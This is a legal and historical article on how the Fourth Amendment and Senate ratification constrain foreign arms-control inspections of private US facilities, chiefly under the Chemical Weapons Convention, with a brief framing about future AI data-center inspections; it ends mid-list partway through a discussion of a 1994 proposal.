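# Foreign inspection of private facilities in the United States: constitutional limits, Senate ratification and AI data centers

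## What American law requires before an inspector may enter a private building

Most modern arms control agreements provide for inspections so that each government can check that the others are keeping their word. Much of what these agreements restrict belongs to private companies. Inspectors who count missiles go to military bases, but those who look for chemical weapons also have to visit ordinary chemical plants, because the same substances go into weapons and into pesticides, plastics and ink. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would probably send inspectors to the data centers where companies train AI models. In the United States, such a visit has to satisfy the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which limits the government's power to search private property, and the agreement itself needs approval in Washington.

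Suppose an inspector from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the 1993 treaty banning those weapons, arrives with American officials at a privately owned pesticide plant and asks to see the production line. She may be a citizen of any country that belongs to the treaty. The inspection is routine because the plant makes a chemical on the treaty's lists, and nobody has accused the company of anything. The United States has promised other governments that she will get in, but the owner was not a party to that promise. If the owner refuses, the officials need a law that obliges the owner to admit her, and usually a warrant from a judge, before they can take her inside.

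### How a treaty comes to bind a company

After negotiations end, the president or someone acting for the president signs the treaty, but signature alone does not make the United States a party. The president sends the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee normally holds hearings and decides whether to send it to the full chamber. The Senate then votes on a resolution giving its "advice and consent", which needs two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. Senators can write conditions into that resolution, and the conditions bind the president. The president, rather than the Senate, ratifies the treaty by making a formal declaration to the other parties after the vote, and may decline to do so. The process can take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) was signed in January 1993, and the Senate approved it more than four years later, in April 1997,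 according to the chronology in Hersey and Ventura's *Challenging Challenge Inspections* (1998).

Article VI of the Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", so a treaty can override a conflicting state law, as the reference article *Missouri v. Holland (1920)* explains. But a treaty does not necessarily bind a private company directly. Some treaties are self-executing, meaning that American courts can apply them without further action by Congress. Most arms control treaties are not, and Hersey and Ventura include the CWC among those that need a statute. The CWC obliges governments to submit reports, destroy chemical weapons and admit inspectors. The statute has to turn those obligations into duties for companies, name the agency in charge and set the penalty for refusal.

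Congress turns a treaty promise into a duty on private owners through implementing legislation, an ordinary statute that passes both houses by simple majority and goes to the president for signature. The version of the Chemical Weapons Convention bill that senators introduced in April 1997 made it unlawful to refuse entry to inspectors and set civil fines of up to $50,000, with each day of refusal counting as a separate violation. An agreement that reaches private buildings therefore needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and then a statute passed by a majority in both the House and the Senate. Until that statute passes, the United States can owe other countries an inspection that its officials have no legal means to force on an unwilling owner.

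### Why a treaty cannot set the Fourth Amendment aside

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reid v. Covert* (1957) is usually cited for the view that the president and the Senate cannot exempt inspectors from needing a warrant by treaty, even though treaties are supreme law. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England. An agreement with Britain gave American military courts exclusive jurisdiction over crimes committed there by American servicemen and their dependents. A court-martial of Air Force officers, with no jury, convicted her of murder and sentenced her to life in prison. The Court heard her case with that of Dorothy Smith, who had killed her husband, an Army officer, in Japan. It upheld both trials in June 1956, but then took the unusual step of rehearing the cases. A year later it held that the military could not try civilian wives for capital crimes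 in peacetime.

The government had argued that Congress could authorize such trials because they carried out the agreements with Britain and Japan. Justice Hugo Black replied that no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". Article VI refers to laws made "in Pursuance" of the Constitution but to treaties made "under the Authority of the United States", which could suggest that treaties are less constrained. Black explained that the framers chose this wording to keep agreements from before the Constitution in force, including the peace treaties that ended the Revolutionary War. Any broader reading, he reasoned, would let the president and the Senate amend the Constitution by treaty without following the amendment procedure.

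Black wrote for only four justices. Felix Frankfurter and John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result only for capital cases. The deal with Britain was also an executive agreement, not a treaty approved by the Senate. But the Court had already said in *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890) that the treaty power does not extend to what the Constitution forbids, and Hersey and Ventura cite the leading summary of American foreign relations law as treating the matter as settled.

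How courts rule in practice is less certain. Yoo, in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), repeats legal scholar Louis Henkin's observation that the Supreme Court had never struck down a treaty provision, and adds that the justices have arguably stretched the law to avoid doing so. His cases concern the structure of government. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), for instance, the Court let a treaty on migratory birds prevail over a state's objections. An owner who invokes the Fourth Amendment has a stronger claim, because the Constitution expressly protects that personal right.

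### How the warrant rule reached businesses

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". It also allows judges to issue warrants only on "probable cause", and requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The Supreme Court has long read these provisions together to mean that a search of private property without consent is unreasonable unless a judge has issued a warrant, with a few defined exceptions. For a time, though, the Court did not apply this rule to health and safety inspectors. In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959) it upheld, five to four, the conviction of a homeowner who had refused to let a health inspector in without a warrant.

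The U.S. Supreme Court reversed course in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). A San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that a tenant was living on the ground floor of a building whose permit, the inspector said, did not allow it. The tenant refused entry three times because the inspectors had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. Justice Byron White held that the city could not prosecute him for refusing. He reasoned that an occupant cannot know whether the housing code calls for inspecting that building, how far the inspector may look, or whether the inspector has any authority. A judge can check these points without reopening the city's decision to inspect the area.

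The tenant argued that a judge should apply the criminal standard and require evidence that his own apartment broke the code. White saw that this would end routine inspection, since a city rarely has evidence about the wiring inside a particular wall. He instead weighed the public need for inspections against the intrusion. The public had long accepted such inspections, no other method was likely to find hidden hazards, and the inspectors were checking the condition of buildings, not looking for evidence of crime. A judge could therefore approve an inspection if the building qualified for inspection under reasonable standards that officials had set for the whole program. This ruling created the administrative warrant, a judge's order for an inspection that rests on neutral selection rules and not on suspicion of a crime. Officials should normally apply for one only after the occupant has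 refused entry, and they may not need one in an emergency.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). The owner of a locked warehouse had refused entry to a fire inspector during a citywide round of inspections, and a court had given him a suspended fine of $100. Justice White compared the inspector's demand with a subpoena for company records. An agency that wants documents must specify them, show that they are relevant and let a court review the demand before any penalty applies. White saw no reason for an agency to face fewer limits when it wanted to enter a building. Officials could compel entry to the parts of a business closed to the public only "within the framework of a warrant procedure". He accepted that officials might reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes, and he did not decide how the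 rule applied to licensing programs.

Justice Tom Clark, in dissent, thought the new warrants would be an empty formality. He predicted that officials would print them in pads of a thousand, with a blank for the street number. He also doubted that people would keep letting inspectors in once they learned that they could refuse. San Francisco's inspectors, who could legally demand entry, had met fewer than ten refusals in a year. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants had refused on 2,540 of 16,171 calls, or about one in six. Chemical companies deal with regulators all the time, so Portland's figure is a poor guide to how often they would refuse, but an inspection program that relies on consent still needs a plan for owners who do.

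### The exception for closely regulated industries

Three years later, in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the liquor trade differently. Federal agents wanted to inspect a New York catering company's locked liquor storeroom. The company's president asked for a warrant, the agents said they did not need one, and an agent broke the lock. The government traced warrantless liquor inspections back to an English law of 1660 and an American law of 1791, the year the Fourth Amendment was ratified. Justice William O. Douglas accepted that Congress has broad power to decide how officials inspect the liquor trade. But the government lost because Congress had set a $500 forfeiture for dealers who refused an inspection and had not authorized agents to break in. Inspectors' powers therefore depend on what the statute authorizes, even where the Constitution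 would allow more.

In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a licensed gun dealer's locked storeroom during business hours, as part of an inspection authorized by the Gun Control Act of 1968. The Court reasoned that the dealer knew he would be inspected because he had chosen a heavily regulated business and accepted a federal license. Several federal appeals courts later extended this reasoning to food and drug makers, according to the legal teaching site Open Casebook.

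In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the government tried to extend the exception to almost every business. The dispute resembled the one at the pesticide plant, except that the inspector was American. On September 11, 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) walked into an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. Bill Barlow, the president, asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said no; the company had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant and, when the inspector had none, kept him out.

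Barlow won by five votes to three. The government argued that federal labor law had long supervised all businesses in interstate commerce. White answered that liquor and firearms were exceptions, with a tradition of close supervision that anyone entering the trade must know about, and that the government wanted to turn the exception into the rule. Barlow's workers saw the back rooms every day, but White said this did not give government inspectors a right to enter without a warrant. The government also objected that warrants would spoil the surprise. White replied that most owners consent, and that after a refusal officials can go to a judge without telling the owner and come back unannounced.

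White also wrote that a warrant would protect the owner if it showed that officials had picked the business under a general plan drawn from neutral sources, such as the spread of workers across industries and the desired frequency of visits. In Barlow's case, the government said in its application that an inspection program existed, but didn't describe the program or explain why it covered his shop. The same requirement applies to inspections under a treaty, so if an international body picks the site, American officials must still be able to tell a judge how it chose.

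Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that a warrant issued without real probable cause does not count as a warrant. He would have let OSHA inspect without one because he considered the program as a whole reasonable. The majority never fully answered his argument about the Fourth Amendment's text, but administrative warrants have remained part of the law.

Three years after Barlow's victory, the U.S. Supreme Court widened the exception again in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld federal inspections of stone quarries without a warrant. The Court reversed a lower court that had sided with a quarry company, although quarries had no history of regulation comparable to that of liquor. It relied on how Congress had designed the program. The mine safety law fixed a minimum number of visits a year, set out the standards a mine had to meet, and required the government to seek a court order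 if an owner refused entry, so inspectors could not force their way in. The Court reasoned that rules this definite gave owners much of the protection of a warrant. It also rejected the age of the regulation as the only test, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify for the exception.

*New York v. Burger* (1987) turned these decisions into a test. Police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard where Joseph Burger took cars apart, and asked for his license and for the book in which state law required him to list his vehicles. He had neither. The officers checked serial numbers in the yard, found stolen vehicles and arrested him. The Court upheld the search. It said that the owner of a closely regulated business has a reduced expectation of privacy, and that a warrantless inspection of such a business is reasonable if it meets three requirements:

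1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulation.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The inspection program is certain and regular enough to stand in for a warrant. The law has to tell the owner that inspections will come and what they cover, and it has to limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

These rules apply only if a court finds that the industry is closely regulated, and *Burger* left the limits of that category unclear. New York required little of junkyards beyond registering, paying a fee and keeping the record book. Justice William Brennan warned in dissent that if this counted as close regulation, few businesses would fall outside the category. The Court revisited the question in 2015.

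### What each kind of entry requires

Under these decisions an inspector can lawfully get past the gate in four ways.

| Basis for entry | Who decides | What the government must show | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The owner or operator | Nothing | Entry on the terms the owner accepts |
| Administrative warrant | A judge | That a law authorizes the inspection and that neutral standards led to this site | An inspection within the limits written in the warrant |
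| Criminal search warrant | A judge | Probable cause to believe that evidence of a violation is in a particular place | A search of that place for the things the warrant describes |
| Warrantless inspection | Congress in advance, then the inspector | A closely regulated industry and a program that passes the *Burger* test | An inspection within the limits of the statute, by force only if the statute allows it |

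An administrative warrant is easy to get for a routine visit under an inspection program, but it is poorly suited to investigating a suspected violation. Evidence of a violation at a particular site can also support one, but the government is then close to meeting the criminal standard anyway. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, outlined a plan for CWC inspections that roughly follows the order of the table. Officials would first ask for consent, which they expected owners to give in most cases. If an owner refused, they would seek an administrative warrant, or a criminal search warrant where an administrative one was not available. Without consent or a warrant, they would enter only in an emergency. The department noted that chemical plants are already heavily regulated, but it used this to support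 administrative warrants and did not claim a right to enter without a warrant.

### Why a foreign inspector counts as the government

The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, not private people, so a burglar breaks the law without violating the Constitution. OPCW inspectors are not American officials. *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (Carnahan, 1991) describes them as international civil servants who may come from any member country. One could argue that the amendment therefore does not apply to what they do in a factory.

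That argument is weak because such an inspector has no power of her own on American soil. She can enter because the United States ratified a treaty and Congress passed a statute. American officials escort her, apply for the warrant and penalize an owner who refuses. In *Lustig v. United States* (1949), a case about a search by city police, Frankfurter wrote that a search counts as federal if a federal official "had a hand in it", and here federal officials take part in every step. Otherwise, the government could invite a foreigner to carry out a search that it may not carry out itself, which is close to what the Court refused to allow in *Reid*.

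Legal writers reached the same result before any inspection took place. Hersey and Ventura found that commentators unanimously considered short-notice inspections under the CWC to be searches, and noted that the 1997 bill also treated them as searches by requiring officials to go to a judge. Yoo describes the inspectors as exercising authority under federal law and, going further than most, argues that people with such power over Americans may have to be appointed as the Constitution prescribes for federal officers.

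### The Chemical Weapons Convention in outline

The CWC forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any weapons and weapons plants they have. The main earlier agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned only the use of such weapons in war and provided no inspections. A ban on production is much harder to check than a ban on use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in felt-tip pen ink but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Yoo cites an estimate that a 1,600-square-foot laboratory could make a hundred tons of chemical weapons in a year.

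The members set up the OPCW to do the checking. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, choose the sites for routine visits and carry out the inspections. What a company has to report, and how often it can expect visitors, depends mainly on what it makes:

- Schedule 1 lists chemicals that armies have used as weapons, or that are a short step from them. The treaty limits how much of them anyone may make.
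- Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals and ingredients for weapons that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
- Schedule 3 lists dangerous chemicals that industry does make in large commercial quantities.
- A further group takes in plants that make many other organic chemicals with no history as weapons.

The last group is by far the largest. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that it covered more than 10,000 American sites, compared with perhaps a few dozen for Schedule 1.

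A site that has to report its activities is called a declared facility and is open to routine inspections, which check that its reports are accurate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretariat chooses which sites to inspect by neutral and objective criteria, and no site outside Schedule 1 would receive more than two routine inspections a year. For the more sensitive plants, the government and the OPCW usually negotiate a facility agreement, which sets the rules for inspecting that particular site. Owners of other sites can request one.

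In a challenge inspection, any member that suspects a violation can demand a visit to any place in another member's territory, declared or not. It must name the site and explain its concern. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member governments, can stop the request within twelve hours by a three-quarters vote. The inspected country may get as little as twelve hours' notice before the team lands. It must let the team inside the site within 108 hours of arrival, and the inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if that country agrees.

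Routine inspections fit fairly comfortably within American law. *Barlow's* requires a neutral selection rule and a declared plant, so a judge could issue an administrative warrant for the pesticide plant. A challenge inspection starts from an accusation against one place, which could be a warehouse or even a private house with no link to the chemical industry. The U.S. Department of Justice told the Senate that officials might need a criminal search warrant for an undeclared site like that, and might not have the evidence to get one. While diplomats were still drafting the chemical treaty, Koplow's *Arms Control Inspection* (1988) similarly concluded that American officials could carry out some kinds of arms control inspection only with a warrant, and others not at all.

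## The first foreign inspectors and the drafting of the chemical treaty, 1958 to 1993

In 1958, thirty years before Koplow wrote, Louis Henkin published *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law*. The book examined the constitutional obstacles to a hypothetical treaty limiting weapons and their manufacture. International inspectors would enforce the treaty by watching from the air, using seismic instruments, questioning people and entering buildings.

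In *Henkin*, a review of the book, Stein (1961) explains that Henkin thought the treaty power was broad enough to allow foreign inspections and that most of them would be lawful. Congress would have to pass regulations like those for other regulated industries, give witnesses immunity so that they could be made to answer questions, and protect companies against abuse by inspectors. Henkin expected all this to burden people no more than the control of "narcotics, or liquor, or firearms, or filled milk". However, he thought that inspecting homes without a warrant might require a constitutional amendment. He also advised that the international body should deal with the US government and leave it to regulate its own citizens, which is largely how the Chemical Weapons Convention works.

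Henkin was writing nine years before *Camara* and *See*, so he underestimated the limits on inspecting factories. But his comparison was a good one, because liquor and firearms became the first two trades that the Supreme Court let officials inspect without a warrant. One of the main questions about the CWC became whether chemical plants could be inspected the same way.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

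In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still handled the SS-25, a permitted missile that was hard to tell from the banned SS-20, so the Americans wanted inspectors at its gate around the clock. The Soviet Union got the same right at one American plant, and the two governments settled on Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, a private company's factory that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile from 1982 to 1987. It became the only American defense plant where Soviet inspectors were stationed continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official history.

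The plant was still making other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through its gates each week. Before the inspectors came, builders put a two-mile double fence around 185 acres and laid a single exit road for any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. The first 22 inspectors arrived in Utah on July 2, 1988. They could watch every vehicle leave, look inside those large enough to hold the first stage of a Pershing II, and patrol the fence. American escorts accompanied them.

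Hercules most likely let the Soviet inspectors in by consent, perhaps written into an agreement with the government. The Federation of American Scientists records that officials spent months planning with the company, and that General Roland Lajoie, who ran the Pentagon's new inspection agency, praised its "cooperation" after a difficult start. General Dynamics, another defense contractor, also seems to have been a willing host at its plant in San Diego, where it served its Soviet visitors swordfish, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*.

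The government could also have relied on its contracts. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a contractor who agreed to an inspection of his accounts to win government business had given up his claim to keep them private. (The Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds.) It is uncertain whether Hercules had signed a clause covering Soviet inspectors. Such clauses were not yet standard for chemical inspections in 1992, when *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton et al. 1992), a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, recommended adding one to the federal procurement rules. The study warned that the government can demand a waiver in return for a contract only if the waiver is rationally related to the purpose of the inspection law.

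Chemical plants were a harder case. Hercules made weapons for the government and had good reason to keep its customer happy, while a pesticide maker may have no government contract. The Soviet inspectors also worked mainly at the gate and along the fence. They were checking for missile stages many feet long, which they could do without sampling what was in the pipes or reading production records. Everyone also knew in advance which plant they would visit.

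### The "open invitation" of 1984

Negotiators in Geneva had been trying for years to write a treaty that would cover the chemical industry. On April 18, 1984, Vice President George Bush brought an American draft to the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of about 40 countries. According to the conference's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he argued that inspectors could check the weapons and plants a country declared, but that the greater danger lay in those it hid. He therefore proposed an "open invitation", under which members would accept international inspections at short notice. He admitted that this openness "would come at a price" for every government, including his own, and said that the United States would accept it.

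Bush offered to open "military or government-owned or government-controlled facilities", although the Christian Science Monitor described the offer as inspection "anywhere, anytime". His offer left out privately owned chemical plants that the government did not control.

The Soviet news agency, Tass, complained that the draft would open every Soviet chemical works to inspection, because the state owned them all, but would exempt most American ones because they were private. The Press reported the complaint in *U.S. plan magnifies checks* (1984), three days after Bush spoke. The following week the chief Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, formally rejected the draft. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets formally reject treaty plan on chemicals*, he calls its inspection terms "deliberately unacceptable" and a cover for a $10 billion American program of chemical rearmament.

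*To Ban Chemical Weapons*, a Soviet pamphlet from that year available from the Marxists Internet Archive, also makes the complaint about ownership. The pamphlet is propaganda, and it overstates the case when it claims that the draft exempted private plants from control, since a few paragraphs earlier it complains that the draft would send inspectors on regular visits to chemical plants engaged in peaceful work. But the Soviet objection to the open invitation was right, because the rule would have exposed nearly all of Soviet industry and little of American industry. Western and non-aligned countries with nationalized industries would have had the same problem.

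Limiting inspections to government property had one legal advantage that Bush didn't mention. As Koplow pointed out four years later, a government has no Fourth Amendment rights against itself, so it can open its own buildings to anyone. Extending inspections to private property to meet the Soviet complaint would make the Fourth Amendment apply.

### Two articles from 1988

That change was under discussion when two American writers took up the constitutional problem in 1988. Koplow, a law professor, found that the Constitution ruled out some inspections, and argued that American negotiators should change their approach and let the Fourth Amendment guide their proposals.

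Edward Tanzman of Argonne National Laboratory, a government research center, addressed a narrower subject in *Constitutionality of Warrantless On-Site Arms Control Inspections in the United States*. In part of the article, he discussed what might happen if an owner asked a court to stop an inspection. Later, in the 1992 study, he worked out a detailed answer to the warrant problem with Stockton and the law professor Barry Kellman. Like Henkin, they assumed that the Fourth Amendment would bind foreign inspectors at private sites.

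Tanzman and his co-authors thought that Congress could make warrants unnecessary for routine inspections by passing a law that treated plants with the more dangerous chemicals as a closely regulated industry. They preferred this to warrants because a judge might refuse one, which would put the United States in breach of the treaty. A judge might also ask for evidence that another country could supply only by exposing its intelligence sources. The proposal was weakest on the requirement in *Burger* that inspections be certain and regular, because the draft treaty did not fix how often inspectors would come and let them read any records they considered relevant. Tanzman and his co-authors wanted the negotiators to tighten both provisions, because an American statute could not do so alone.

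They called challenge inspections without a warrant the hardest constitutional problem in the treaty. These inspections start from suspicion and follow no schedule, so the warrant exception for closely regulated industries does not cover them. They suggested that Congress might extend the exception to challenge inspections of declared plants, or require companies to accept such inspections as a condition of a license to hold listed chemicals, but they had doubts about both ideas. A safer course was to write the treaty so that a country could lawfully limit an inspection that its constitution did not allow. The United States had already proposed such a rule for undeclared sites.

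### Washington retreats

GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that the 1991 draft treaty still built on the American proposal of 1984. But a challenge inspection could now reach any location or facility, whoever owned it. In July 1991 the United States proposed making these inspections much less intrusive at undeclared sites. The challenged country would have to give inspectors the "greatest degree of access" it could after taking account of property rights, legal obligations and national security. It could keep them out of the site for up to a week. If it did not want them inside at all, it could offer a flight over the site, a view from a raised platform or sensors that would show any tampering.

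A second American paper, in August, dealt with declared plants and proposed more access for inspectors. Where a facility agreement was in force, they would have free access to the area it covered.

The July paper's three grounds for limiting access are the best guide to why the US government changed its position. Stockton and his co-authors wrote that the risk to national security information had been a significant issue throughout the negotiations. Government sources also told them that "legal obligations" meant the Constitution. It is unclear how much each concern mattered, but challenge inspections of any building could include weapons laboratories and expose private companies' trade secrets. Bush had offered to accept the burdens of openness in 1984, but during his presidency his government decided to accept fewer of them.

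Critics on the right later treated the retreat as a mistake. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation brief against the treaty, listed the retreat as an American concession that helped to speed up the negotiations. Yet many of the treaty's opponents also objected that foreign inspectors would have too much power over American companies, a problem that stricter inspections would have made worse.

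### The compromise in Part X

Negotiators finished the treaty in September 1992, and governments began signing it the following January. Its Verification Annex sets out the inspection procedures, and Part X covers challenge inspections. The rules in Part X fall between the American positions of 1984 and 1991.

| | US draft, 1984 | US proposal for undeclared sites, July 1991 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
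| Sites covered | Government-owned or government-controlled | Any | Any |
| Time limit for access | 24 hours after the request, according to the Soviet pamphlet | One week after the other country names the site | 108 hours after the team lands |
| Grounds for limiting access | None, according to the Soviet pamphlet | Property rights, legal obligations, national security | Constitutional duties on property and searches; protection of sensitive sites and of unrelated confidential information |

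Part X relies on managed access, in which the inspected country and the inspectors negotiate limits on what the team sees. A company can lock away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. The two sides can also agree that inspectors will choose a number of rooms at random and enter only those. In return, the inspected country must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. For instance, the company might lift part of a cover to show that the machine underneath could not be used to make nerve gas.

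Managed access protects secrets, but it does not help if an owner refuses entry and no judge will issue a warrant. A separate clause in Part X deals with this by requiring a country to give the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights or searches and seizures. This wording is narrower than the "legal obligations" in the American paper of 1991, so a government cannot keep inspectors out by passing an ordinary law against them and then citing it. The clause also covers declared plants, which the American proposal had left without that protection.

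The negotiators added a limit that bars a country from using its constitution to hide activities the treaty forbids. Yoo thought the clause seemed to let a government cite a warrant requirement as a reason to change an inspection, but he found it unclear how this would work in practice.

If another country suspects on thin evidence that a private American warehouse holds nerve gas, the owner refuses entry and a judge finds no probable cause, American officials can cite the Constitution and offer air samples from outside the fence or shipping records instead. This complies with the treaty if the warehouse is empty, but if the government is hiding nerve gas there, it has violated the treaty both by keeping the gas and by using the Constitution to conceal it. The accusing country cannot tell which is true without the search that the judge refused. The clause therefore lets the United States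 obey its own courts without violating the treaty, but other countries have to accept some doubt about whether it is complying. They can also cite their own constitutions when the United States asks to inspect their facilities.

### How many American sites

The INF Treaty had put Soviet inspectors at a handful of American sites, most of them military. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the chemical treaty's broadest group of plants alone would include more than 10,000 American sites. Inspectors would pick from that group at random, as Yoo notes, so most of the plants could expect few visits or none. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996) puts the number of American makers and users of industrial chemicals subject to the inspection rules at over 11,000.

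The Office of Technology Assessment told Congress in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) that earlier arms treaties had rarely touched private industry. Large chemical companies supported the chemical convention but worried that inspectors from rival countries would steal trade secrets. The agency thought that careful preparation could control the risk, and that inspections might add only a little to the industrial espionage companies already faced. It also expected few challenge inspections at declared chemical plants, because routine visits would settle most doubts.

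The agency was more worried that companies might sue to keep foreign inspectors out unless Congress resolved the constitutional questions in the implementing legislation. It warned that the resulting delays could seriously embarrass the government.

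## The constitutional arguments over the convention, 1993 to 1998

President Bill Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993, and American lawyers argued about its inspections for the next five years. They presented many of the main arguments to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 1996, when Congress was considering both the treaty and a first version of the implementing legislation. The government and its critics agreed that the Fourth Amendment applied to these inspections, but disagreed about what a judge would have to see before letting OPCW inspectors in and whether foreigners could carry out the search at all.

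### The government's case

Richard Shiffrin, a deputy assistant attorney general, appeared before the subcommittee on September 10, 1996, to defend the U.S. Department of Justice's plan to ask owners for consent first and seek warrants if they refused. He expected few refusals because the chemical industry supported the treaty. If an owner did refuse a routine inspection, he argued, officials could get an administrative warrant under *Barlow's*, since owners who had declared their plants knew that inspectors might come.

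Under the bill then before Congress, officials seeking a warrant would have to swear to a judge that the treaty was in force, that the site was subject to the kind of inspection requested, that they had followed the required procedures, and that the inspection would be reasonable and stay within the treaty's limits. The warrant would name the site, the areas and documents open to inspection, the start and end times, and the people taking part. As far as the treaty allowed, inspectors could not look at prices, research, patents, personnel files or most sales records.

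Shiffrin treated a challenge inspection of a declared plant the same way. Inspecting an undeclared site might require a criminal search warrant, because the site probably fell outside the regulated chemical industry. If officials lacked the evidence for a warrant, the inspection would not go ahead, but he said the United States would still "remain in full compliance" under the treaty's constitutional clause.

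This was a good answer for routine inspections. Even Hersey and Ventura, who thought the treaty unconstitutional, attacked only challenge inspections. They wrongly assumed that routine inspections would mostly affect government plants and companies closely tied to the government. Most of the sites were ordinary chemical plants, but those plants would be declared, and *Barlow's* covers them.

The promise to get a warrant was less secure than Shiffrin suggested. Yoo pointed out that the House bill of 1997 provided only that officials "may seek" one. The version the Senate passed in May 1997 required an administrative warrant if the owner refused consent. Until Congress settled the wording, owners had to rely on the department's promise.

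Rotunda (1998), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Political and Constitutional Issues*, noted that the treaty's constitutional clause appears only in the rules for challenge inspections. If a judge refused a warrant for a routine inspection, the United States could not cite the clause and might be in breach of the treaty. Such refusals should be rare, because a neutral rule for selecting facilities is enough to obtain a warrant.

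### Why challenge inspections fit none of the existing rules

Hersey and Ventura reviewed every rule that allows officials to search a building without criminal probable cause, and argued that none of them permits a challenge inspection of an ordinary private site.

They began with the administrative warrant. In *Camara* the Supreme Court had in mind a fairly light inspection, under a plan that covered many similar buildings. A challenge inspection goes to one building that an accuser has picked, and it can last 84 hours. Inspectors may take chemical samples and search company records and computer files. Hersey and Ventura added that inspectors would rarely find anything, because chemical weapons are easy to move and hide. This point is weak, since *Camara* allowed inspections without any evidence about the particular apartment. The objection that challenge inspections follow no general plan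 is much harder to answer.

It is also a problem at declared plants, where Shiffrin thought an administrative warrant would be enough. The owner of such a plant expects routine visits, but an accusation from another government is not a neutral rule for choosing which plants to inspect. Under *Barlow's*, officials can instead rely on specific evidence of a violation, but the judge would then have to examine the accuser's evidence. The Senate later took the stricter view in Condition 28, which called for a criminal warrant for any challenge inspection that an owner refuses.

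The bills' wording made the constitutional problem worse. For a challenge inspection, officials had to swear that the site was subject to one, which is true of every building in the United States. They also had to give the judge the accusing country's reasons, but the 1997 bill required the judge to issue the warrant promptly once the sworn statement was complete. In testimony published as the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997), Yoo told the subcommittee that a warrant would be legitimate only if the judge was free to refuse it.

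Hersey and Ventura argued that the exception for closely regulated industries did not fit either. Makers of pens and detergent use chemicals that can go into weapons, they noted, but have no reason to expect a search for nerve gas. Challenge inspections would reach so few sites that no owner could see one as a normal part of doing business. The junkyard inspections in *Burger* took place during business hours and covered one trade, while a challenge inspection can run day and night in any industry. But Shiffrin had already conceded that undeclared sites probably fell outside the exception, so on those sites Hersey and Ventura were arguing against a position the government had not taken.

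Rotunda went further and argued that even the Dow Chemical Company is not closely regulated. He relied on *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), in which the Supreme Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a 2,000-acre Dow plant from the air without a warrant but said that Dow had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings. This does not prove his point, because a closely regulated company also keeps some privacy, and the case did not involve inspectors entering Dow's buildings under a program like the one in *Burger*. His reading of *Dewey* is more convincing. A mine inspector who was refused entry had to sue, which let the owner argue his side before a judge, while the chemical weapons bills gave owners no such hearing.

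Another line of cases allows searches without a warrant when the government has "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985) the Supreme Court allowed a school official to search a student's purse, and in 1989 it allowed drug tests for railway workers and some customs employees. The government has to show that getting a warrant would be impractical. Hersey and Ventura argued that the treaty gives officials plenty of time to see a judge, up to 108 hours. They also said, mistakenly, that courts had never applied this exception to a home or a business. *Griffin v. Wisconsin* (1987) had upheld the search of a probationer's home. But a probationer is serving a sentence under official supervision, so the case would not have helped the government much against a factory owner.

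National security arguments also gave little support for inspections without a warrant. In 1972 the Supreme Court required a warrant for wiretaps on domestic groups. Some appeals courts later allowed the president to wiretap foreign powers and their agents without one, but an American soap company is neither a foreign power nor an agent of one. Rotunda records that in 1994 Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick claimed that the president could order foreign intelligence searches without a warrant. Shiffrin did not rely on that power when he defended the chemical inspections two years later.

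### Gray's new exception and Pilon's attack on the old one

David Gray had tried to solve the problem in the Columbia Law Review in 1994 by combining two of these exceptions. As Hersey and Ventura describe his proposal, inspectors could enter a business without a warrant under four conditions:

- The government has a special need for the search.
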